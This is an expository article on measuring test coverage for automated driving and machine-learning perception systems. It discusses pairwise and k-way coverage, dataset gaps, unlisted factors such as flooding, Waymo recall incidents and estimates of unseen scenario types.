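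The 82% is the share of variable pairs for which the tests include every combination of values, not the share of all value combinations tested. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate their measure with four tests of four yes/no variables. Only two of the six variable pairs have all four combinations, which gives 33%. The tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 fit this description, yet they contain 19 of the 24 possible value combinations for pairs, or 79%. Anyone who reports "pairwise coverage" should therefore specify which measure they mean.

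Cheng and colleagues add weights and rules to the count. They call the result k-projection coverage, where k has the same role as t. Each class has a weight, and a combination needs as many data points as the product of its classes' weights. If violent rain has weight 3 and a sun below 10 degrees has weight 2, the developers need six recordings of the two together. Further recordings of that pair add nothing:

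k-projection coverage = Σ min(recordings, required recordings) / Σ required recordings

Both sums include every possible combination of k classes for every group of k attributes. In one of the paper's examples, three attributes have three classes each, and every class has weight 2. Three of the six data points fall in one cell, two in another and one in a third, and no two of these cells have a class in common. Coverage is 15/18, or 83%, for k = 1 and 18/108, or 17%, for k = 2. For k = 3 it would be 6/216, or 2.8%, partly because each combination requires eight data points.

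For a fixed k, the amount of data required grows only polynomially with the number of attributes. If each of n attributes has c classes and no weight exceeds β, the total requirement is at most

C(n, k) × c^k × β^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes. Doubling the number of attributes from 20 to 40, with three classes and weights of 1, raises the number of pairs from 1,710 to 7,020. The number of full combinations grows from 3.5 billion to about 12 billion billion.

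Rules remove impossible combinations from the denominator, just as exclusions do on a full grid. To calculate joint coverage exactly, the developers must count the full combinations that satisfy all the rules. Cheng and colleagues show that this is #P-hard in general, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this kind of counting, though it can still be easy when the rules are simple, as in the VerticalCAS study. For pairwise coverage, software only has to find, for each pair, one full combination that contains it and obeys the rules. Finding one can also be difficult in the worst case, but it is often much easier than counting them all.

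Cheng and colleagues tried this on images for a system that detects the car ahead. They used six attributes: weather with three classes, and five others, such as the number of lanes, with two each. They excluded combinations that put a car in the second lane of a one-lane road, which left 72 full combinations and 69 pairs. They started with five images, and their software then chose six more combinations, which they rendered with a driving simulator. The 11 images cover all 69 pairs but at most 15% of the full combinations. The software chose one image at a time because finding the smallest set is hard. For triples, they prove that even deciding whether one more image can raise coverage to a given level is NP-hard.

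*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* describes a way to find the gaps without listing every missing cell. If nobody tested the car in violent rain, the pattern "violent rain, any sun, any speed" describes all 30 empty cells. The paper calls this a maximal uncovered pattern, because every broader pattern has enough data. It also defines the maximum covered level, the largest t at which every t-way combination that matters has enough data. Domain experts decide which gaps they can ignore, such as impossible combinations.

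The paper applies this to COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 criminal defendants, using sex, age group, race and marital status. With a threshold of 10 people, each value on its own has enough data, but 19 of the 102 pairs of values don't. For example, only two people in the dataset are both widowed and Hispanic. Another 23 gaps appear only in triples, and 23 more only when all four attributes are combined.

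Such gaps can make a trained system less accurate for the missing group. When the researchers trained a classifier to predict reoffending without any Hispanic women in the data, its accuracy on 20 Hispanic women was below 50%, compared with 76% overall. Accuracy for this group rose as they added up to 80 Hispanic women to the training data, while overall accuracy stayed the same. The test group is small, but the result shows that overall accuracy may not reveal such a gap. Listing the gaps can be slow, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

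### The evidence from software failures

The case for a small t comes mainly from studies of conventional software. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Kuhn and others examined fault reports from several projects and found that testing all pairs could detect over 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90%. In a similar study, testing all six-way combinations could detect nearly all faults. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a guide to testing systems such as self-driving cars, likewise reports that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors. It recommends testing all combinations of five to seven factors for high assurance.

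These findings support triples much more strongly than pairs. They also fit how people write software, since a condition such as "if the road is wet and the speed exceeds 80" usually refers to only a few variables.

But fault reports contain only faults that someone triggered and noticed. With three equally likely classes per attribute, a fault that requires particular classes of two attributes affects one random use in nine, while one that requires particular classes of six affects one in 729. The second kind is more likely to remain undiscovered, so the studies may underestimate how common it is. This matters less for programs with millions of users, who will eventually try almost everything.

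Qin and colleagues also tested whether t-way coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests finds. They compared 295,624 sets of tests across eight open-source projects and concluded that it does. This is stronger evidence than the small studies of image datasets described earlier, but the faults were in ordinary programs.

There is also some evidence from driving software. NIST cites experiments by Klück and others (2023) in which tests based on triples found every type of fault on the researchers' list, while random testing and a search for dangerous scenarios did not do so in every experiment. NIST also describes a fatal crash that tests based on triples might have missed. It involved a car in autonomous mode, a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. If each of the four factors describing the truck and sky had three classes, pairwise tests would be certain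 to include a white truck against a bright sky. But such a test would have only a one in nine chance of also including the right height and angle, if those were chosen at random.

### Whether learned systems follow the same pattern

A neural network has no written conditions that combine two or three named attributes, so the software studies don't directly apply. Researchers have instead studied whether combinations missing from the training data predict where a network will fail.

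Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing two datasets by their t-way combinations. If T is the set of combinations in the new data and S is the set in the training data, the measure is

set difference = number of combinations in T but not in S / number of combinations in T

A value of 0 means that the training data contain every combination in the new data. The best-known example uses aircraft images from northern and southern California. The slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) report that the northern images contained 98% of the combinations in the southern images, while the southern images contained only 88% of those in the northern images. A model trained on the southern images performed worse on the northern ones, but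 a model trained on the northern images had no such drop on the southern ones.

Coverage correctly indicated which move was riskier. But this is a single pair of regions, so a coin toss would have had a 50% chance of being right. The regions could also differ in ways the labels didn't describe.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) examined the idea in more detail using handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and which of 25 regions it occupies in a map produced by a second network. The four values form six pairs, and an image counted as covered if all six pairs appeared in the upright data.

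| Rotation | Pairs in the rotated images missing from the upright data | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 5% | 75% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 10% | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7% | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 7% | 20% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 9% | 17% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on uncovered images, so missing pairs helped to identify difficult ones. But at 90 degrees it recognised only 21% of covered images, although it had seen every pair of values they contained. The share of missing pairs was also a poor predictor of overall accuracy. The share was 7% at 15, 60 and 75 degrees, but accuracy at those angles was 95%, 27% and 20%.

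Cody and colleagues do report a steady relationship between accuracy and coverage measured in the opposite direction, as the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images. Even that correlation disappeared in early experiments without the map regions. They present their results as a rebuttal of Li and others, who found no correlation between a network's errors and the coverage of its neurons. But neuron coverage and coverage of data properties are different measures, so the results don't settle that dispute.

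In later work with RarePlanes, a collection of aircraft images, Lanus, Lee and Freeman deliberately left some conditions out of the training data. This had a statistically clear effect on precision (the share of the model's detections that were correct) for landscape type and hour of day, but not for season or the camera's maximum viewing angle. Experiments like this could help developers decide which attributes to include in the pairs. NIST and Virginia Tech are continuing the research in a joint project, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, which has produced courses and a tool for exploring dataset coverage.

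### Two results from 2026

The newest studies seem to disagree about pairs. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) supports a small t. Arif and colleagues altered images or text in several ways at once, for example by changing an image's brightness, contrast and scale, with six levels for each change, including "none". Three changes make 216 tests: one with no change, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. They trained a simple statistical model on the 91 tests with at most two changes, then used it to predict a network's accuracy in the other 125.

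Across five tasks, including traffic sign recognition, aggregate errors were below 7% for combinations of three or four changes. The largest error was 10.9 percentage points in the region where all three changes were at level 3 or above. Single changes and pairs therefore contained most of the information about average accuracy.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, looked for individual failures instead. They asked models questions about photographs after altering both the photograph and the question's wording. The photographs and the wording each had five kinds of alteration, such as blur or typing errors, at four strengths, giving 20 × 20 = 400 joint conditions. They tested all 400, so they could check what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

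For two Qwen models, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without alterations and with each of the 40 single alterations. More than a quarter of those questions failed in at least one joint condition, though fewer than 0.6% of all the joint answers were wrong. Wan and Wang then compared ways to choose 25 conditions per question:

| How the 25 conditions were chosen | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
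|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Conditions in which other models had failed most | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays had 100% pairwise coverage but missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions. Random errors explain little of this, because about 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers reran them.

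The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A perception system's average accuracy can change smoothly as conditions get worse, even if the system fails on each photograph under a different combination of conditions. Pairwise tests may therefore be enough to estimate how often the system fails across a domain, but they are much weaker evidence that no dangerous combination remains.

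*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* describes a failure that involves more than two attributes. The researchers generated images of minivans with different viewpoints, sizes, colours, weather and backgrounds. A classifier mistook 300 of 1,000 images of small orange minivans, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, for snowplows. Changing only one of these attributes from the ordinary image didn't mislead it. The researchers found the combination using an array of 1,230 of the 18,720 possible descriptions (6.6%), which covered all triples. Covering triples can therefore reveal complicated errors, but if an error needs more than three attributes, finding it is partly luck.

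### What the developers still have to choose

The meaning of "all pairs" depends on how developers divide conditions into attributes. Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of each alteration as separate attributes, which gave them four attributes and arrays of 25 tests. If they had treated each altered photograph and each altered question as a single value, they would have had two attributes with 20 values each, and covering all pairs would have taken all 400 tests. Splitting an attribute can therefore allow developers to make the same claim of 100% coverage with far fewer tests. A developer should publish the list of attributes along with t.

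Continuous attributes still need bins, and a test at one point in a bin may not represent the rest of it. Pairwise coverage makes narrower bins practical, because doubling the number of bins per attribute only quadruples the number of pairs, however many attributes there are. With ten attributes and 50 bins for each, fewer than 30,000 tests are enough to cover all pairs, while a full grid with only five bins per attribute needs almost 10 million. Developers who can run a fixed number of tests can therefore choose between narrow bins with a small t and wide bins with a larger t.

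The remaining objection is that a failure can depend on more than t factors. Defenders can reply that t can be raised and that six-way coverage is often possible in simulation, which is a good reply for software with explicit rules. For perception, nobody has established a comparable maximum for the number of factors behind a failure, so developers should supplement the array with tests chosen in other ways. In Wan and Wang's experiment, the failures of earlier models were the best guide for choosing tests. A carmaker that replaces its camera software could use the old version's failures in the same way.

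### Splitting the domain into parts

Developers can also limit the interactions they test by dividing the system or its domain into parts and testing each part separately. This allows any number of attributes to interact within a part, but assumes that attributes in different parts don't interact. Pairwise testing instead assumes that no failure depends on more than two attributes, though they can be any two.

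Suppose the example car's camera is affected only by rain and sun, and its brakes only by rain and speed. The developers can test the camera in 4 × 5 = 20 combinations and the brakes in 4 × 6 = 24, which makes 44 tests instead of 120. With more attributes the savings are much larger. If ten attributes have five bins each and divide evenly between two independent functions, the total is

5^5 + 5^5 = 6,250 instead of 5^5 × 5^5 = 9,765,625

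Amersbach and Winner proposed this approach, which they call functional decomposition, to overcome the explosion of parameter combinations in automated driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) cites their paper. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, also notes that a single driving function depends on far fewer conditions than the whole car does.

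The sum is valid only if the parts don't affect each other in untested ways. Suppose the developers test the camera at low speed, and it detects obstacles 50 metres ahead in heavy rain. They test the brakes by signalling an obstacle 50 metres ahead, and the car stops from 80 km/h in 41 metres. Both parts pass, but neither test measures how speed affects the camera. If vibration at 80 km/h blurs the image and cuts the detection distance to 35 metres, the complete car hits the obstacle.

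Interactions can also make a system safer than its individual functions. In an example from the literature review, a camera system misses a vehicle in a few frames and the tracking software fills the gap. Developers therefore must analyse how errors pass from one function to the next before combining the results.

Dividing the domain instead of the system leads to similar problems. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tested software for a locomotive that moves between tracks in a Munich rail yard. They divided one short journey into four micro-ODDs, each with a different track layout. They also replaced the many possible kinds of obstacle with plain cubes, from 0.5 to 3 metres wide. They simulated eight scenario variations, running each one once with each of six cube sizes and once without a cube, for a total of 56 tests.

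These few tests revealed several faults. The software often failed to detect the largest cubes. Its map was also too coarse on curves, so the locomotive stopped for obstacles on a neighbouring track. The method is useful for finding faults early, while they are still cheap to fix.

But all 56 tests took place in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Rain, fog and darkness would need separate micro-ODDs, and the total stays small only if the developers can avoid repeating every track layout in every kind of weather. Tests that start again in each section can also miss problems that build up over a journey, such as dirt on a sensor or a growing error in the locomotive's estimated position. To catch these, the developers would have to add some complete journeys. They could choose the journeys with a covering array, so that every pair of conditions from different parts appears in at least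 one of them.

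## Factors that are not on the list of attributes

Full grids and covering arrays combine only the attributes that developers have listed. An unlisted factor is a condition that affects the car but isn't on the list. It has no bins, so a gap in its coverage can't show up as an empty cell or pair.

Suppose the example car's developers drive ten tests in each of the 120 cells. They have run 1,200 tests and can report 100% coverage at a hit threshold of ten. Suppose also that one encounter in 2,000 on real roads involves cargo that has fallen off a lorry, whatever the rain, sun and speed. If each test is one encounter on a public road, the probability that no test includes fallen cargo is

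(1 − 1/2,000)^1,200 ≈ 0.55

There is therefore a 55% chance that the developers have never tested it. If they test only in a simulator, the chance is 100% unless somebody has programmed fallen cargo into the simulator.

There is a further 33% chance that exactly one test includes the cargo. The developers record that test by its rain, sun and speed, like the other nine in its cell. If the car hits the cargo, they see one failure in ten and might attribute it to drizzle or bad luck. Raising the hit threshold to 50 cuts the chance that no test includes the cargo to 5%. But 6,000 tests would include it only three times on average, probably in three different cells.

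Once the car is in service, it meets the cargo much sooner. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each with 100 encounters a day, would meet the cargo about 50 times a day.

### How a factor gets left off

Sometimes a factor is missing from the list because nobody has thought of it. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, argue that one can always come up with another type of traffic scenario. They say a single new object on the road, such as a kangaroo, may be enough to challenge a system.

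Developers may also leave out a known factor to keep the grid small. Three classes of tyre wear would triple the example car's grid to 360 cells. The developers can avoid this by running every test on worn tyres, if they are sure that the car never does worse on new ones. They should also publish the factors they left out and their reasons, so that a regulator can tell whether each omission was deliberate.

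A factor can also be left out because a broader attribute seems to cover it. The example car's developers measure rain in millimetres per hour, which doesn't describe the spray behind a lorry or the depth of water on the road. An hour after a storm, an underpass may still be flooded even though the rain has stopped. Driving into that underpass falls in the driest rain bin, so an earlier test on a dry road in the same cell counts as covering it.

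Which factors matter depends on the system. In their review of scenario metrics, de Gelder and colleagues give the example of the colour of the vehicle ahead. A complete description of the scenario must include the colour only if the system responds differently to different colours. A list of attributes that was adequate for one version of the car's software may therefore be inadequate for the next.

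### Adding a factor lowers the score

Suppose the developers notice the problem and add standing water to the list, with two values, present and absent. None of their tests included any. The table shows what happens at a hit threshold of one:

| Measure | Before | After adding standing water | New tests needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint coverage | 120 of 120 (100%) | 120 of 240 (50%) | 120 |
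| Pairwise coverage | 74 of 74 (100%) | 89 of 104 (86%) | 6 |

Joint coverage has halved, although the car is as safe as it was the day before and the developers know more about its weaknesses. Ten such factors would make 122,880 cells, and the 1,200 tests could cover less than 1% of them. A company that has promised its regulator 100% coverage therefore has a reason not to look for new factors.

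Pairwise coverage weakens this incentive. The new factor forms 30 pairs with the existing 15 bins, and the old tests already cover the 15 pairs in which standing water is absent. Six tests in standing water, chosen to visit every rain, sun and speed bin, cover the rest. But the tests could still miss a failure that involves standing water, high speed and a low sun together.

A regulator can also ask for coverage on both the old and new lists of attributes, to see whether coverage fell only because the list got longer or because there was less testing.

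### Flooded roads

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled 3,791 robotaxis in 2026 because of flooded roads. Its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an incident on 20 April in which an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. This appears to be the car that Claims Journal (2026) reported was swept into a creek in San Antonio.

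Waymo doesn't describe its tests or its list of attributes in the filing, so the filing doesn't show that standing water was missing from a grid. The car detected the water, which suggests that Waymo had considered flooding to some extent. But Waymo hadn't resolved how the car should respond on faster roads.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood. A month later, several of its cars had trouble in floodwater in Atlanta. According to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), one passenger's car got stuck three times on one trip, once after driving onto a flooded road at normal speed.

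Waymo told the newspaper that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. Such alerts are one of several inputs to Waymo's weather monitoring. They are useful, but they describe the weather over a region, while the danger depends on how deep the water is on one street. A grid with the attribute "flood advisory, yes or no" would have placed those streets under "no" when they flooded. A burst water main can also flood a road on a dry day. Waymo didn't answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to that.

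### A blackout

In December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. Waymo wrote that this procedure had worked in smaller outages. On the Saturday of the outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

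A dark traffic light is easy to list as an attribute, and a car could pass every test at one. The trouble came from how many other cars needed help at once, which isn't a condition of the junction. Suppose a company's staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour it holds 600 requests and a car joining it waits 15 minutes. The car, the junction and the weather are the same in both cases. Developers who test one car at a time would need an attribute for the state of the whole fleet to tell the two cases apart.

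### Driving that fits no category

Developers can look for omissions by checking how much of their recorded driving the list describes. De Gelder and colleagues did this with their German motorway recordings, which had scored 100% on combinations of category and tag at a threshold of ten. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as if it were the automated car, and checked every instant of its journey against their ten scenario categories:

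time-based coverage = instants that fall in at least one category / all instants

The result was only about 75%. In the remaining quarter, either there was no nearby vehicle or none was doing anything on the list. Adding a "no leading vehicle" category would raise the figure to 100%.

This check found a gap that the tags couldn't reveal, but vague categories easily satisfy it. De Gelder and colleagues note that "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" would together describe every instant and still miss important information. The example car's grid has the same weakness. Its bins cover the whole range of each attribute, so every moment within the ODD falls in some cell and the check always gives 100%.

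A stricter version of the check tests whether each nearby vehicle plays a main part in at least one scenario. Vehicles two lanes away never did, because none of the ten categories gave them a role. These vehicles can go unexamined even when every instant counts as covered.

Neither check can find a factor that the recordings don't contain. The motorway data contain only the paths of cars and trucks, so spray or fallen cargo wouldn't show up as unexplained driving. Software that misclassifies scenarios can also raise the score by reporting scenarios that never happened.

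### How much data would have revealed a new type

Hauer and colleagues ask how much driving developers must record before they can stop expecting new scenario types. They assume there is one undiscovered type with a chosen frequency p, then calculate how many scenarios must be recorded to have a chosen probability τ of including every known type and the assumed one. De Gelder and colleagues describe the method as an estimate of the number of untested types, but it doesn't count them.

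This is the coupon-collector problem with unequal frequencies, which they solve by simulation. If the imagined type is much rarer than all the others, it almost entirely determines the answer, and a simple formula comes close:

scenarios needed ≈ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

The formula gives about 46,050 scenarios for a 99% probability of seeing a type that makes up one scenario in 10,000. Hauer and colleagues got 46,561 in a simulation with 45 known types. In their invented example, the developers already have 50,000 scenarios, so they can be 99% confident that no type this common is missing. They would need about 513,000 for the same confidence about a type ten times as rare. A 95% chance of meeting the example's fallen cargo, which appears in one encounter in 2,000, takes about 5,990 encounters.

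The calculation assumes that the recordings are independent samples of the driving in question. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenario types that are common in the mountains. They also say that p is hard to choose in advance.

The answer depends on how finely developers divide the scenarios, too. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to the same motorway recordings. They object that preset tags can't detect scenarios nobody anticipated, so they let a neural network form the categories. It compresses each three-second scene into a short list of numbers and assigns it to the nearest of a fixed set of categories. The table shows how many scenarios they needed for a 95% chance of including every category and an imagined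 new one with a frequency of one in 1,000:

| Categories | Scenarios needed | Would their 9,841 training scenarios be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | Yes |
| 128 | 29,986 | No |
| 253 | 35,773 | No |

The same recordings are complete with 64 categories and incomplete with 128. Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that the number of categories makes little difference. The two results seem compatible, because the amount of data needed depends on how rare the rarest category is. A category seen once in 9,841 scenarios would have an estimated frequency of about 0.01%, and it would take about 29,500 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. In the earlier study, too, the required number rose from about 3,000 to 46,007 when some known types were as rare as one in 10,000.

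A network that forms its own categories doesn't need tags, but someone still has to choose its inputs. Here they were only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. The network also assigns every scene to its nearest category, however strange the scene is. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data to include similar numbers of lane-change and straight-driving scenes, so the frequencies in the data don't match those in real traffic.

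### The Good–Turing estimate

A simpler calculation estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind nobody has recorded before. It is known as the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all encounters

Suppose the developers have recorded 10,000 encounters and sorted them into kinds, 25 of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is then 25/10,000, or about one in 400. A car with 100 encounters a day would meet a new kind roughly every four days.

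This works because an encounter picked at random from the 10,000 can stand in for the next one. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 25 encounters whose kind occurs once.

The estimate adds up the chances of all unseen kinds, however rare each one is. This is a useful addition to the calculation by Hauer and colleagues, which considers one imagined type at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of encounter, each with a frequency of one in 100,000. After 50,000 encounters, the developers will have met about 393 of them. They could correctly say that no kind as common as one in 10,000 is missing, but the other 607 still make up 0.6% of all encounters. About 303 kinds will have occurred exactly once, and 303/50,000 is also 0.6%. (The method of Hauer and colleagues would ask for more data here as well, once the newly found kinds were on the list.)

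The estimate is unreliable when there are few recordings. If every kind in the 1,200 tests occurs at least twice, the estimate is zero, although fallen cargo could well be missing. Recordings from the same drive or of the same event can also make the estimate too low. If ten cars pass the same fallen ladder, they produce ten encounters, so the ladder no longer counts as a kind seen once, even though it fell only once. Developers should therefore count separate events rather than encounters.

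The estimate also depends on someone recognising that an encounter is of a new kind. If the annotators label a flooded street "rain", the recording is grouped with thousands of others and doesn't add to the count of kinds seen once. The estimate is useful for kinds that the labels distinguish, but it doesn't measure the chance of meeting an unlisted factor that the annotators overlook. Coarser labels will usually make the estimate smaller.

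### Looking for patterns in the errors

If an unlisted factor is present in the test data and causes failures, the failures may resemble one another. Suppose the car's camera network makes errors on 100 of 10,000 images. Unknown to the developers, 200 of the images show heavy spray from a lorry, and 30 of the errors are on these images. The error rate is 15% with spray and 0.7% without.

This is almost invisible on the grid. If the spray images are spread over half of the 120 cells, each of those cells has about one error on average, compared with 0.6 in the others. But if software groups the images by appearance, many of the spray images may end up together. An engineer who looks at that group can name the factor, add it to the list and collect more examples. In the minivan study described earlier, by contrast, researchers started from named attributes and searched their combinations, so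 they could find surprising combinations but not a factor missing from the list.

Searching many groups also produces false alarms. If the software forms 1,000 groups of 50 images and the true error rate is 1% everywhere, one or two groups will contain at least four errors by chance, a rate of 8% or more. The developers should check each suspicious group on new images before they believe it. The search also can't find a group when there are too few examples to form one, as when only one of the 1,200 tests includes fallen cargo.

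### Monitoring in operation

A fleet in service collects far more examples than any test programme. If the car hits fallen cargo in one of every ten encounters, the 1,000-car fleet would have about five such collisions a day, and its operator would soon know. But passengers and other road users bear the risk while the operator learns.

Monitoring can prompt a quick response, but a fix can fall short, as Waymo's recalls over motorway construction zones show. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and had updated the software on all its driverless cars by 29 June.

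Eleven more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo then stopped using motorways nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents.

Construction zones are a known hazard, but the label "construction zone" can cover many different conditions, including a sign at a ramp, a row of cones and a lane that police have just closed. The available records don't show how Waymo had divided construction zones up for testing. A developer who fixes the problems seen so far may find that other conditions under the same label cause new ones.

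The order of events can also matter. Waymo issued another recall after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A grid could include whether an officer is directing traffic and whether the car can see the officer. But an officer who was never visible and one who had just disappeared from view would still fall in the same cell, unless the developers added an attribute for earlier events.

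Monitoring works only if the operator notices the event and keeps the right data. A log that contains only rain, sun and speed does not help find a fourth factor. If the developers keep the camera recordings, then when they learn of a new factor, they can label it in old drives and find out how often the car has already encountered it.

### Can anyone show that a list is complete?

The car-industry standard ISO 21448 assumes that developers don't know all the dangerous scenarios. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers should reduce the hazardous ones, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, object that the standard lacks details on how to select scenarios for testing. A developer who follows the standard still has to argue that the search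 for unknown hazards was thorough enough.

Other researchers have tried to argue that a list can be complete. The review by de Gelder and colleagues credits Glasmacher and others with the first such argument, which concerns a set of scenario categories, their definitions and the relations between them. Glasmacher and others treat completeness as a yes-or-no property for a particular use, so a set could be complete for motorway driving but not for city driving.

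Layered taxonomies offer some support for this position. They group conditions under headings such as roads, weather and traffic, which developers work through one at a time. Defenders can argue that every physical condition belongs under some heading, so a careful team will eventually reach it. This is a good argument for using a taxonomy as a checklist, because a team working through road surfaces is more likely to think of standing water than a team without a taxonomy.

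The disagreement is about what "complete" means. A list can be complete in the sense that every moment of driving falls into some category. Developers can prove this by defining one category as the absence of another, as with "no leading vehicle". But a regulator needs to know whether the categories separate all the conditions that change the car's behaviour. That depends on the car as well as the road, and nobody can yet list every visual detail that affects the output of a neural network that interprets images. The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument about cars on public roads. Completeness is more plausible on a closed site, such as a tunnel with no other traffic, because the operator can keep many factors out instead of listing them.

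A list can also include every attribute in the ODD and still omit conditions that occur where the car drives. De Gelder and colleagues point out that the car must cope with the conditions it meets, whether or not its designers included them. They leave it to future research to measure how well an ODD covers those conditions.

Even without a complete list, one failure can help identify others. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that after the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also put out traffic lights across a city and leave many cars needing help at once, perhaps with damaged roads and no mobile network. Developers can test part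 of this by simulating a whole fleet, making every car request help in the same minute and then cutting the connection.
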